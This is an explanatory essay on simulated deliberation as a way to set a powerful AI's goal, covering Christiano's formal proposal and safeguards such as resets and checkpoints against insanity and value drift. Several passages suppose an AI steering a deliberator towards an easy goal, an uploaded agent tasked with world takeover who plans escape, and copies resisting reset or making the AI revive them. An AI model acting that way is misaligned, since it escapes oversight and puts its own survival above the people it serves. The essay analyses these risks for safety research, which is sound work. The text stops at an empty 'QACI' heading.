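# Safeguards against insanity and value drift in simulated deliberation

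## How a simulated person's reflection can define an AI's goal

Some AI safety researchers have proposed simulated deliberation as a way to give a powerful AI its goal. The designers define a process in which a simulated human thinks for a very long time about what is worth wanting, and they build the AI to pursue whatever that human would conclude, rather than writing the goal down themselves. But someone who reflects alone for a thousand years may lose their mind, or may end up with values they would have found repellent at the start, and the AI would pursue the result anyway. The safeguards against this resemble familiar precautions such as backups, second opinions and deadlines, but they have to work with nobody present to operate them.

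The method is based on indirect normativity, which means specifying an AI's goal by pointing to a process that would work out the right values, instead of listing them. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of referring to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term, explains the motive in *Superintelligence* (2014). We may not know what we truly want or what is in our interest. If a machine far more capable than humans gained a decisive lead over everyone else, the values its makers had installed would shape the whole human future, and a list of values written today would carry today's mistakes into it.

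*Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, lists indirect normativity alongside three other methods from Bostrom's book for giving a machine acceptable motives. Direct specification means writing out the rules or goals. Domestication means giving the machine modest ambitions. Augmentation means starting with a mind whose motives are already decent and making it smarter. Simulated deliberation also involves a good deal of augmentation, since it gives an ordinary human more time and computing power than any human has ever had.

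### Christiano's 2012 proposal

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano turned the idea into an exact definition in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano 2012), posted on his blog Ordinary Ideas on 21 April 2012. He did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but to his knowledge it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without caveats. The construction has four parts: a human, an environment, a period of reflection and an output.

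The human comes first, and here the proposal has its cleverest move. A working emulation (a software model of a particular brain that behaves as that person would) is beyond present technology. But the definition only needs a mathematical description that picks out one person's mind, and nobody has to be able to run it. Researchers would record an enormous amount of data about a volunteer, covering what reaches her senses and how she responds, perhaps with brain imaging as well. The virtual human is then the simplest system that matches the record, as Katja Grace puts it in *Superintelligence 21*, her notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book. If the length of a program measures its simplicity, this comes to

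H = the shortest program h such that h(x) = y for every recorded input x and response y.

No one could find H by search. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog essay critical of the scheme, compares this kind of definition to that of the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but very hard to compute exactly.

There is a fair argument that H would closely match the volunteer, because a brain model with small errors would mispredict the record, so a rich enough record would rule out most models that are slightly wrong. However, the record also contains traces of the cameras and of the world around the volunteer, and the definition has to separate her from them somehow. The record also covers only ordinary days, so matching it doesn't show that H would behave as she would in the deliberation, which will be nothing like an ordinary day.

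The environment is easier to define. It is a virtual room with a terminal connected to an idealized computer, which can have as much memory and speed as anyone could want because nobody has to build it. The person in the room can use the computer to run vast numbers of copies of herself as research assistants, or to design a better way to reflect.

Then she reflects, for centuries of subjective time or much longer. At the end she enters a utility function at the terminal. A utility function is a rule that gives every possible state of the world a number, with higher numbers for better states. The AI's goal is to maximize the function that this process would output.

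The AI does not have to run the process to act on this. It has to make good guesses about the result, in the way that a person can guess what a friend would decide after a week's thought. Suppose it has several candidate functions U, each with some probability P(U) of being the one that the deliberator would produce. It then chooses the action a that maximizes

Σ_w P(w | a) · Σ_U P(U) · U(w),

where w ranges over the ways the world might turn out. In words: for each possible outcome, average its value over all the candidate functions in proportion to their probability, then average over the outcomes that the action might bring about.

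A hypothetical example shows how derangement (the loss of the ability to reason, remember or judge) enters this sum. Suppose the AI assigns 60% probability to a function U₁, 30% to an alternative U₂, and 10% to U₃, the function the deliberator would write if she had gone mad. Each action has one certain outcome.

| | U₁ (60%) | U₂ (30%) | U₃ (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 10 | −20 | 0 | 0 |
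| Action B | 6 | 5 | 0 | 5.1 |
| Action C | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |

The AI ranks A and B sensibly, preferring the action that is decent under both sane candidates. But it chooses C, because the formula doesn't discount U₃ for coming from someone who has gone insane and may write very large numbers. If the definition accepted only scores between 0 and 1, U₃ could add at most 0.1 to the value of any action. This cap helps only while the AI is unsure how the process ends. If the AI works out that it ends in insanity, the weight on U₃ rises to 100% and the cap does nothing.

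One early critic thought the whole approach was a distraction. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a 2012 reply on the discussion site LessWrong, objected that the proposal leaves every detail of how to extrapolate someone's values to simulated researchers. The critic wanted people to work directly on neuroscience and decision theory instead of trying to define "the perfectly safeguarded wish" about whom to upload and how to look after them. The proposal does leave those details to the deliberator, but that is its purpose. The outcome then depends entirely on the condition of the person doing the work, so the proposal relies mostly on the safeguards the critic dismissed.

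### What changes when the reflection is hypothetical

Christiano's process is an example of counterfactual deliberation, a period of reflection that is exactly defined but need never take place. In a real experiment, a doctor would notice if an isolated volunteer stopped making sense, and someone would let her out. In Christiano's process, the definition alone determines the result, just as the definition of pi determines its digits. The AI's designers can edit the definition before they switch the AI on, but afterwards no operator is watching and there is no event to interrupt.

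The AI's makers also can't count on it to step in. A capable AI might well see that the deliberator loses her mind in year 300 and that its makers would be horrified. But they gave it the goal of maximizing what the process outputs, which includes the output of a deranged deliberator. The AI has no reason to disregard that output unless the definition of its goal excludes it.

Using a hypothetical person has advantages too. The AI can't flatter, drug or threaten someone who exists only in a definition, and if it starts with a poor guess about her conclusions, it can correct the guess as its reasoning improves. Christiano later turned to deliberation by real people, who lack this isolation from the AI. The hypothetical person can also lose it if she uses her computer to simulate the AI. She might do this to find out what the AI would do with a draft of her utility function. The AI's behaviour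 would then affect what she writes, giving it a motive to steer her towards a function that is easy to satisfy.

The computer is dangerous even if she never simulates the AI. Christiano's proposal inspired the central idea of *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, which considers an unrestricted search through all possible future worlds. Some of those worlds meet every criterion on the searcher's list but are terrible, and anyone who inspects them closely risks being persuaded that they are good. A deliberator with unlimited computing power can run this search in good faith as soon as she starts deliberating.

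So every safeguard has to be in the definition from the start, or the deliberator has to set it up herself from inside. Some notation makes the difference exact. Let s₀ be the complete starting state, including the simulated brain, the room and the contents of the computer's memory. Let s_t be the state after t steps, and F the rule that turns each state into the next:

s_{t+1} = F(s_t).

The right-hand side has no term for outside help. If the deliberation ends at step T, the AI's goal is U = out(s_T), where out(s_T) is what the deliberator has entered at the terminal. Some designs replace one copy of the deliberator with another along the way. In those designs, copy k leaves its successor a handover note, n_k, and copy k+1 starts from (s₀, n_k), which is the original mind in the original room with only the note added.

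A safeguard can be built into the definition, as a feature of s₀, F, T or "out", or chosen by the deliberator inside the simulation. The deliberator's choice appears in the sequence of states without changing the rules.

A monthly restart written into F works even on a deranged deliberator, because she has no say in it. But whoever writes F has to choose the interval in advance, and they know less about long deliberation than anyone who has tried it. If an important line of thought takes six weeks and doesn't fit into a note, no copy will ever finish it. The deliberator could instead arrange a check herself. On her first day, she could save a copy of her own mind and tell the computer to wake it once a year to interview her. She could then change the interval as she learned what works. But she could also delete the copy decades later, and she would do so if she had a growing delusion that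 it was plotting against her.

In a halfway arrangement, the definition provides a lock that enforces any rule the deliberator commits to. Her early, presumably sane self can then bind her later selves. But these rules block good ideas as well as bad ones, and she commits to them when she has hardly begun to think.

Safeguards in the definition also influence what the deliberator concludes. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* makes this point about the simulation as a whole, using the example of hunger. Designers might leave hunger out of the model because hungry people reason worse and are less charitable, but the capacity to go hungry also seems to be part of what grounds our sympathy for others. The essay concludes that the designers have only hidden their value judgements in decisions about implementation. A monthly restart also involves such a judgement, because it favours conclusions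 that someone can reach in a month or pass on in writing.

### Derangement, drift and endorsed change

When a deliberator changes her mind about what matters, she may be in any of three situations. A safeguard that treats them all alike will either miss the dangerous ones or prevent her from learning anything.

Derangement here is a non-clinical term for losing the ability to work out what one's values imply. Suppose that after two centuries the deliberator can no longer follow a proof she wrote the week before, and has become convinced that the flicker of the terminal is a message to her. She is deranged in this sense even if her values have not changed.

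Value drift is a change in what the deliberator cares about that does not count as learning or growth. Suppose she began with a strong concern for suffering and has since spent ten thousand years building formal theories of the good. Suffering is awkward to fit into the theories, and she has gradually stopped caring about it. She now wants a universe with a simple description. Habit and long absence from anyone in pain changed her, rather than any fact or argument. She would still pass any test of memory or logic. Even a smaller change in her values could do harm, because a very powerful optimizer would magnify it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* warns that maximizing a reasonable approximation of the right utility function can look extremely different from maximizing the right one.

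An endorsed change is one that the person accepts as an improvement. Suppose the deliberator starts out indifferent to fish, studies their nervous systems, concludes that they feel pain, and begins to care what happens to them. Her earlier self would probably agree, if shown the same evidence, that the deliberator had learned something.

The last sentence describes the change as judged beforehand. Afterwards, the lover of simple universes endorses her change too, and may pity her former self for being so sentimental. So "endorsed" means little unless we specify who endorses the change and when, and people dispute who should decide. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an encyclopedia entry on a closely related idea, extends a person's present way of deciding by supposing that she knew more, understood herself better and had time for more arguments, "so long as the arguments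 weren't hacking my brain". Almost everyone would accept this condition, which correctly separates growth from corruption but leaves open how to tell which of the two an argument would cause.

The final utility function alone can't show whether it came from sound reasoning or value drift. A deliberator who ends up giving no weight to insects may have found good evidence that insects feel nothing, or may have grown tired of thinking about them, and she could enter the same function in both cases. To tell these cases apart, a check has to examine how she reached the function or what another version of her would say about it.

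### Five devices

Most of the safeguards can be either built into the definition or arranged by the deliberator. The stopping rule is an exception, because the definition has to specify where the AI reads the output.

- Saved states and resets keep a complete copy of the deliberator, called a checkpoint, and restart her from it on a schedule or after an alarm, which is called a rollback; QACI, a later proposal in the same family, relies on short runs of this kind.
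- Limits on handover notes restrict what one copy may tell the next, so that less of a bad state of mind travels along with the results.
- Review by fresh copies has a deliberator who starts from s₀, with none of the later experience, examine what an older one has produced or become.
- Measurement against a baseline puts the same questions to the deliberator at intervals and compares her answers with those she gave at the start.
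- A stopping rule is a condition, fixed before the deliberation begins, that ends it and determines which output counts.

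## How long reflection can go wrong, and the evidence from humans

A deliberator can fail in several ways, and a safeguard against one may not protect her from another. Loneliness or a software fault mainly threatens her ability to reason. A badly timed argument, or ten thousand years of small accidental shifts, could change what she cares about without impairing her reasoning. Nobody has emulated a person, so the evidence comes from people whose situations partly resemble hers: Antarctic crews, volunteers in a mock spaceship, prisoners in solitary confinement, and philosophers surveyed by questionnaire.

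### Isolation and monotony

Isolation is the most obvious way long reflection can cause derangement. Other people correct us more than we notice. Someone who suspects that her colleagues are mocking her can ask a friend, who will usually tell her if she has stopped making sense. If she is alone in an unchanging room, no one corrects her, and she has little to think about except her own earlier thoughts.

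Something like it may happen at Concordia, a French-Italian station in Antarctica that nobody can reach in winter. *Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments* (Cantisani, Schmutz and colleagues, 2026) reports a ten-month study of twelve crew members there, using wearable sensors that recorded who was near whom and four rounds of questionnaires. Loneliness and conflict rose, cohesion fell, and the crew became more suspicious. Their average score for "ideas of reference" (believing that others are watching or gossiping about you) rose from 18.5 in month 3 to 22.4 in month 6, on a scale from 16 to 80. One member scored in the severe range for paranoid thinking, though everyone had passed psychological screening.

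The researchers suggest a feedback loop. A lonely person becomes alert to threats, reads hostility into what others do, and withdraws. The others then treat her coolly, which confirms her suspicion. The data fit this explanation but don't establish it. The comparison of months 3 and 6 was post hoc, and its p-value of 0.03 matches a one-sided test (a two-sided test would give about 0.06), though a model using all four rounds also found an upward trend. The researchers call their work a case study of a single crew. They also suspect that close confinement with other people did more harm than isolation, because suspicion rose with time spent near others. A deliberator would have no crewmates to fall out with unless she worked alongside copies of herself.

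People vary widely in how they cope with confinement. Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, studied six men who spent 520 days sealed in a mock spaceship in Moscow. Two of them showed no disturbance or distress. Another reported symptoms of depression in 93% of the weeks, but the symptoms were mild to moderate in only a little over a tenth of the weeks. One of the two men who reported most of the conflicts developed lasting insomnia and frequent lapses of alertness. On a scale from 0 to 100, the crew's average confusion score rose from 4.6 in the first quarter of the mission to 7.7 in the last. That is far from insanity, and all six men finished without major health problems, according to *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System*,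 a report on a similar experiment.

Solitary confinement is closer to the deliberator's situation in one respect, since the prisoner is alone. Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues (2020), in *Shedding Light on "the Hole"*, reviewed 13 studies covering 382,440 inmates, about 23% of whom had been in solitary. In the five studies whose symptom measures could be pooled, covering 4,517 people, inmates who had been in solitary scored 0.45 standard deviations worse than other inmates, so the average isolated inmate had worse symptoms than about two-thirds of the rest. For psychotic symptoms, which bear most directly on derangement, the gap was 0.35 standard deviations.

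An earlier synthesis, restricted to administrative segregation, found no effect on psychosis or cognitive functioning. Luigi and colleagues object that 48% to 67% of its effect sizes for psychological symptoms came from one disputed study in Colorado, where the comparison group had also spent time in segregation. But some studies in their own review also count against their conclusion. In one, from Canada, isolated inmates improved over two months.

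Some of the extra symptoms in isolated inmates were also probably there before they were isolated. Giguère, Dellazizzo and colleagues (2025), in *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement*, found that inmates with a mental disorder had 1.23 times the odds of ending up in disciplinary confinement. Their evidence that confinement disrupts thinking is weak. One study did find more disordered thought and perception, but it compared mentally ill inmates with other inmates who were also in confinement, so it is little evidence of what confinement does. In another, prisons moved 40% of 55 previously healthy inmates to a psychiatric unit, but there was no control group. The evidence linking confinement to self-harm is much stronger (about ten times the odds, among 134,188 inmates of New York jails), but people can be desperately unhappy and still reason well.

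Much of this may not carry over to an emulation. Prisoners contend with fear, humiliation and sometimes lights that never go off. The designers could give the deliberator a garden, a library and good sleep, and they could pick a volunteer like the two men who coped well in Moscow. Her first few years would probably go fine, but even a tiny yearly risk adds up over a long process. If she had a 0.1% chance each year of slipping into a delusion she couldn't escape, she would have a 63% chance of doing so within a thousand years. No study of six or twelve people over a year or so could detect a risk that small.

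### Faults in the emulation, and old age

The deliberator is defined as the simplest program that matches a record of the volunteer's ordinary days. A fault too small to show in the record could still ruin a long deliberation. Suppose the program weakens every memory by an extra one part in 10,000 per day. Over a month of recording, each memory would lose an extra 0.3% of its strength, which would hardly affect what the volunteer said or did. After a century, less than 3% of its original strength would remain. She could keep written notes, but she might no longer understand why she had once found them convincing.

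This fault would drive her insane. The same fault in whatever part of the program produces sympathy would cause value drift instead. She would reason as well as ever but care slightly less about other people each year. No study of humans provides evidence about either case.

Even a perfect emulation would have to hold several centuries of experience, which no brain has ever done. In *The Age of Em*, a book about a future economy of emulated workers, or "ems", the economist Robin Hanson (2016) argues that brains become inflexible with experience, like other complex systems that adapt to their surroundings. He expects that within "a subjective few centuries" ems would be unable to compete with younger ones and would have to retire.

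This is a conjecture by analogy, and a deliberator wouldn't need to be competitive at work, but inflexibility would still be a problem for her. It isn't derangement, and it offers some protection against drift, since a rigid mind is hard to lead astray. But it also preserves any mistakes she made while she was still flexible. If Hanson is right about the timescale, she would spend most of a ten-thousand-year deliberation defending views she formed in the first few hundred years.

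### Obsession, power and the absence of peers

A line of thought can grow because the deliberator works on it, whether or not it deserves the work. Suppose she is weighing two equally good schools of ethics, A and B, and starts with one argument for each. Every month she picks a school to study, with a probability equal to its share of the arguments so far, and finds one more argument for that school.

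Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. A's share of the arguments moves around a lot at first and then settles at a level that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. The first few picks largely determine that level. After a thousand months, her opinion would barely change from one year to the next. She could easily take this stability as a sign that she was nearing the truth, even though another run of the same process could settle just as firmly at a different level.

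Each month's reasoning in this example is sound, so the result is drift. It becomes derangement if she can no longer weigh objections, for example because her theory explains every doubt as a symptom of weakness. She might also write the obsession into a handover note, so that the next copy starts with it.

Ordinary thinkers have rivals who want to prove them wrong, whereas the deliberator has assistants, many of whom may be copies of her and share her blind spots. She can delete them, and she knows that whatever she types at the terminal will decide the future. Some people in this position would probably come to think that their own tastes deserved special weight. That would count as value drift, even if they could defend their new opinion of themselves with valid arguments.

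There is very little direct evidence on this, but three small studies asked isolated crews about their values:

- Sandal and Smith (2024), in *Personal Values Among Crew Members During Long-Duration Space Missions*, surveyed twelve people during four to six months on the International Space Station. Benevolence became less important to them and power became more important.
- Ma, Sandal and colleagues (2019), in *Personal value diversity in confinement and isolation*, found the reverse in four Chinese volunteers confined for 180 days. Power mattered less and less to them, and benevolence mattered more by the end. Universalism, a concern for people in general and for nature, declined.
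- Sandal, in *"Groupthink" on a mission to MARS*, followed the six men in Moscow, who came to care less about achievement and tradition. They increasingly saw their values as alike, and they were highly reluctant to express negative feelings about each other.

These studies included so few people, and their results for power were so contradictory, that they can't predict which way a deliberator would drift. They do suggest that the people someone lives with can affect their values. Ma and colleagues think their volunteers may have adjusted their values to live together in a small group. A deliberator surrounded by obedient copies has no need to adjust to anyone, and the crews' reluctance to criticize each other suggests that even real colleagues may stop correcting each other.

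### The order in which she meets the arguments

Philosophers often test moral principles on invented cases. The best known is the trolley problem. In the version called Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to shove a man into the boxcar's path. Most people think pushing the man is worse than diverting the boxcar.

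*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order in which people read the cases affected their judgments, though it shouldn't, and that professional philosophers were about as susceptible as everyone else. The same researchers' follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested new participants, 497 with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), the average rating for Switch was 3.2, or slightly good, when it came first. The average was 4.2, or slightly bad, when Switch came after Push or after Drop, a similar case in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor.

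Order also affected whether people saw a moral difference between the cases. Of those who read Switch first, 24% rated Push and Switch equally, compared with 45% of those who read Push first. Philosophy training made no detectable difference to this effect. Among 99 ethics specialists the shift looked larger, from 26% to 56% across both pairs of cases, though this could be chance.

The follow-up also tested a way to reduce the effect. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and different versions of the case. They took about twice as long over the first case as the other participants (a median of 98 seconds instead of 49), but order affected both groups equally.

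Ninety-eight seconds of reflection is weak evidence about what a century of it would do. A more worrying result is that order affected answers no less among philosophers who said they had held a stable opinion on these issues before the experiment, and who had presumably had years to think. This comparison rests on fewer people and on their own reports that their opinions were stable.

Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, argue that the order of cases changes only judgments of acts that people normally consider acceptable. This is a little too strong, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman also found a small effect on Push, though the effect on Switch was several times larger. So a deliberator who spends her first years on repellent examples might come to condemn things she would otherwise have allowed.

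Her utility function would presumably rest more on general principles than on single cases, and the evidence that order affects principles is weaker. In the 2012 experiment, order influenced whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. In one order 62% accepted it, and in the other 46% did. In the follow-up the figures were 62% and 59%, which is no detectable difference. However, the scenario philosophers happened to read did influence their principles. Of those who had read Drop, 32% said that it is morally better to do harm face to face than at a distance, compared with 22% of those who had read Push.

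Many philosophers reply to such findings that professionals resist the influences that mislead everyone else. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) call this the expertise defence in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. The two experiments count against a simple version of it. In *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, Kauppinen defends the usual methods of ethics by arguing that expertise with thought experiments depends on how one considers them. That seems fair, because philosophers don't normally do ethics by rating cases on a seven-point scale.

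Unlike philosophers, the deliberator could also use her computer to take a separate copy of herself through every possible order of the arguments, which for ten arguments means 3,628,800 orders. She would learn which of her conclusions depend on order. She would still have to decide what to do when the copies disagreed, and all of them might be reasoning well.

### Slow change with nothing to correct it

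Drift doesn't need a bad argument or an obsession. Moods, habits and chance associations nudge a person's values all the time, and the nudges can add up even if they have no common direction. Let v_t stand for her values after t years, and e_t for that year's random nudge:

v_{t+1} = v_t + e_t.

If a typical nudge has size σ, after t years the volunteer will typically have moved a distance of about σ√t. If σ is 0.01, on a scale where 1 is the distance between her values and values she would find repellent, she moves about 0.1 in a century, which her friends might not notice, and about 1 in 10,000 years.

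Now suppose that something pulls her back by a small fraction k of the way towards her original values v_0 each year:

v_{t+1} = v_t − k(v_t − v_0) + e_t.

With k at only 1%, her typical distance levels off at about 0.07, however long she continues. So whether there is a steady pull, even a weak one, matters more than the size of the nudges.

In ordinary life, family, work and the disapproval of neighbours all provide some of this pull. The space station crews may be an example. Their values shifted during the mission, but Sandal and Smith found no lasting change when they compared the crews before and after. Twelve people are too few to be sure, but going home seems to have undone the change, and the deliberator never goes home. She does keep her temperament and basic emotions, if the emulation is accurate. Those might preserve her sympathy for a crying child, but they would do less to stop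 her views on the ideal number of people in the universe from gradually changing, because emotions give little guidance on that question.

### Whether one person's reflection converges

A more optimistic view deserves some weight. People often become wiser with age, and they catch their own mistakes when they have time to review their thinking. *Living on the edge*, a study based on interviews with 24 people who had lived in polar stations or on simulated space missions, reports benefits to well-being as well as strain. Hanson expects older ems to be calmer, more trusting and more agreeable than young ones. The deliberator can also read about every failure described here before she starts. For example, once she understands Pólya's urn, she can spend half her time on whichever school of ethics she has been neglecting.

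That last defence works only if she recognizes the problem while she still wants to fix it. She may discover some kinds of failure late, after they have already changed her. But the optimist can accept a good deal of temporary error, provided that reflection eventually corrects it. Let R(v) be the values she would hold after another year of reflection, starting from v. Reflection leads to a single answer if each year brings any two starting points closer together by at least some fixed proportion:

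|R(v) − R(w)| ≤ c · |v − w|, with c < 1.

A standard theorem then guarantees exactly one resting point, which she would approach wherever she began. The effects of an early accident, such as meeting the arguments in an unlucky order, would fade.

This is a reasonable hope for questions of fact. Two deliberators who disagree about whether fish feel pain can study the same nervous systems, and the evidence brings their views closer. The hope is much less clearly reasonable for questions about what ultimately matters. Someone who reads Push first may conclude that both acts are wrong, while someone who reads Switch first may conclude that diverting the boxcar is fine but pushing is not, and justify this with the doctrine of double effect. Both positions are consistent, and further thought could easily entrench each of them. The experiments questioned people only once, so they don't show whether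 the difference would last.

Contributors to AI safety forums pressed this doubt in 2025 and 2026. One argument is that even an individual's values may have no unique equilibrium, and that where they settle, if they settle at all, depends on the person's surroundings. A related argument, originally about whole societies, applies just as well to one person. She may sincerely approve of each small change as it comes, even though she would have been appalled at the start by where the changes lead. Her approval at each step therefore doesn't show that her values are converging.

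An opposing view holds that learning should change only our means, not our ultimate ends. On this view, the deliberator should work out what her present ends imply, and any change in those ends is corruption. This would give reflection a fixed target, but it assumes that her values are already sorted into ends and means, and most people's aren't. If she starts to care about fish, for example, she may be unable to tell whether she has applied an old concern for suffering to a new case or acquired a new concern.

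The definition always produces an answer, because the starting state s₀ and the rule F determine everything that follows. If her reflection has many possible resting points, the output is one of them, and which one may depend on something as trivial as which book she opened first. If she never comes to rest, the output also depends on when the process ends.

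## Saved states and resets

Most of the ways a long reflection can go wrong take time to develop. Few people go mad after a week alone in a comfortable room, and a person's values barely change in a month. So the designers could run the reflection for a thousand years without any copy living through more than a month. At the end of each month, a fresh copy would start from the checkpoint s₀, read her predecessor's handover note and carry on.

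In the earlier example, a 0.1% yearly risk of an inescapable delusion adds up to 63% over a thousand years. With monthly resets, the chance that some copy becomes deluded is still 63%, because the copies together live through the same thousand years, but each delusion ends at the next reset. The chance that the last copy, who enters the utility function, is deluded falls to about 1 in 12,000, leaving aside anything harmful she has read in a note. If the risk grows with time spent alone, resets also make delusions rarer.

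Resets also limit random drift. On the earlier scale, where 1 is the distance to values she would find repellent, random yearly nudges of 0.01 would move her about 0.3 in a thousand years if nothing pulled her back. A copy who lives for a month would move about 0.003.

However, resets can't fix a problem already present in s₀. If the volunteer was in a bad mood when the checkpoint was saved, every copy will start in that mood.

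### Shulman's tested copies

Resetting emulations to keep their values stable is discussed in work on their economics and politics. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such a group could save a worker's state regularly, find the moment when she was most productive, and start a copy from that moment whenever a short task came up. It would delete the copy when the task was done.

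Shulman thinks the group could produce trustworthy workers in much the same way. It would put copies of a saved state through psychological tests and staged situations, and inspect their software directly. Experience might still change the copies' values, so they would consent to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by fresh copies of the same saved state, "preventing ideological drift".

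The tests are informative because all the copies start out identical, so what the test copies do in their first month is good evidence about what every later copy will do in hers. The designers can't test the hypothetical deliberator this way before they switch on the AI, because nobody can run her. But if the interval is short, they can partly make up for this by putting the real volunteer in a room with a terminal for a month and watching what happens, which they could never do for a thousand years. They can also add that month to the record that defines the emulation, so that the deliberation is closer to the data behind it.

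Shulman's examples are soldiers, officials, police and treaty inspectors. We might want the same values to govern decisions in these jobs year after year, though he points out that the technique could preserve an appalling dictatorship as easily as a liberal constitution. But a deliberator is supposed to change her mind if she finds a good reason to. A reset erases the changes she endorses along with any value drift, and only what she has written down survives.

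### A new start every hour

A thought experiment that circulated on AI safety forums uses a much shorter interval between resets. Researchers find a scientist with Gandhi's ethics and Einstein's intellect, upload her, and run her at enormous speed with the mission of taking over the world and making it friendly. They reset her to her original state every subjective hour. She can leave her next copy a virtual book or library, but nothing more complicated.

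No one can prove that values won't drift in an hour, but they have much less opportunity to drift than in a thousand years. The drawback is that she can hardly read the library in an hour, let alone add to it. Some participants in the discussion preferred a week.

A middling interval between resets is attractive. Suppose each copy needs eight working hours of reading to catch up. That takes a fifth of her time if she runs for a 40-hour working week, and about 5% if she runs for a month. Random drift grows with the square root of the interval, so going from a week to a month roughly doubles it. Going from a month to a year multiplies it by another three and a half, but frees at most about 5% more of her time. On these numbers a month looks about right, but the answer depends heavily on how much there is to read.

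The copy may also come to resist being reset. She could fill the library with plans for escape, and her successors, who start out as obedient as she did, might find them convincing. One response is to choose a volunteer whose willingness to be reset will last at least an hour. This favours short intervals, but it doesn't guarantee that a copy will accept the reset, since each one reads a different library from the one before.

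The scientist in this story actually runs and acts in the world, so she might escape. A deliberator who exists only in a definition can't, because the rule F resets her whether or not she agrees. But she still influences the output, so a copy who fears deletion could write a utility function that makes the AI bring her back, however much that harms everyone else. The reset therefore gives her a personal stake in a question she is supposed to consider on its merits.

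### Whether a reset wrongs the copy

Some participants in the forum discussion called the hourly reset mass murder. Over a thousand subjective years it would end nearly nine million copies.

Shulman gives several reasons why a copy might not see it that way. He cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity (overlapping chains of memory, intention and character) rather than identity. On such views, deleting an emulation and replacing her with a copy made the night before might be no worse than waking up after a wild party with no memory of it. Other emulations might care about their own survival but accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier might accept death.

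Philosophers disagree about whether a person survives being replaced by a copy. Shulman reports a 2009 survey in which more than a third of them accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives a teletransporter that destroys her body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that she dies. But as he notes, the question concerned a person's descendants, and a fresh copy is more like a sibling, because she continues from the checkpoint and remembers nothing of the month her predecessor has just lived through.

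Philosophers haven't settled whether deleting a copy is a kind of forgetting or a kind of killing, and the answer affects which reset interval does the least harm. If it is forgetting, the harm depends on how much each copy loses. Losing an hour is trivial, but losing thirty years of memories and friendships would be terrible. If it is killing, the number of copies deleted matters more, and hourly resets are far worse than one reset every thirty years.

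If the AI only reasons about a hypothetical person in general terms, it probably can't wrong her. But predicting what someone will conclude after long reflection may require a simulation so detailed that it is itself a person, who lives through the month and is then deleted. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay on methods of this kind, raises the concern that accurate simulation might create beings to whom we have responsibilities.

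A gentler reset could pause old copies and store them. Holden Karnofsky, in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, suggests that temporary copies could finish a task and then retire to a pleasant virtual life, running slowly to save money. A deterministic simulation wouldn't even need to store the copies, because s₀, F and the notes are enough to recreate any of them exactly. The AI could bring them all back later if its eventual goal favours doing so.

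Another approach is to rely on consent. *Shulman On Superorgs*, Robin Hanson's reply to Shulman, points out that copies could agree to the terms of their lives before they exist. But the volunteer gives that agreement on day one, and the person who faces deletion has since had a month to think about it.

The need for consent also biases the choice of volunteer. One suggestion in the forum discussion was to choose someone enlightened in the Buddhist sense, who would not be anxious about losing a self. She might deliberate calmly, but she would also have to decide how much it matters whether billions of other people survive, and the designers would have chosen her partly because she didn't much mind about her own survival. Shulman mentions that a group could use psychological techniques to strengthen its members' willingness. Using them on a deliberator would be worse still, because they would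 alter the values the process is supposed to start from.

### Experience that takes years

Some things are hard to learn in a month. A person may need to spend years caring for a sick parent, or trying to live by a moral theory, before she understands what is wrong with her opinions. A fresh copy can read her predecessor's account of those years, but reading about grief is unlikely to change her the way grieving would.

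In his reply to Shulman, Hanson raises the related objection that relying on brief copies of a single version for work could greatly reduce innovation. Copies who spend a long time on different tasks adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge these adaptations into one mind. The version that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. A deliberator who needed to understand both animal minds and the mathematics of infinite populations would probably face the same problem.

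Shulman's scheme has a partial answer. When a job would outlast a worker's peak state, the group can let her learn what she needs, save a new snapshot, and make the short-lived copies from that. The deliberator could likewise study for ten years and then be saved as the new checkpoint.

But a new checkpoint keeps the drift along with the experience. If the definition adopts a new one every year for a century, the last checkpoint has a hundred years of both, just as if there had been no resets. A single ten-year course of study, followed only by month-long copies, would limit typical drift to about 0.03 on the earlier scale. The designers have to decide how much the simulated person needs to mature before they stop updating the checkpoint.

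Sobel (1994) discusses a similar arrangement in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, where he argues that it is unworkable to define what is good for you as what you would want if you knew everything relevant. As *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* explains, he claims that you can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave you unable to experience another without bias. The most plausible fully informed adviser would therefore live each possible life in turn, with amnesia in between, and get all her memories back at the end. Sobel objects that remembering a life from her new perspective may be quite unlike living it, and that the process might drive her insane. Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, dismisses the worry about insanity as an obvious anthropomorphism. That is fair if the adviser is an ideal reasoner by definition, but the deliberator here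 is supposed to be a simulated human. Resets avoid the shock of recovering the memories because no copy ever gets them back, but for the same reason no copy can compare the lives from experience.

### QACI

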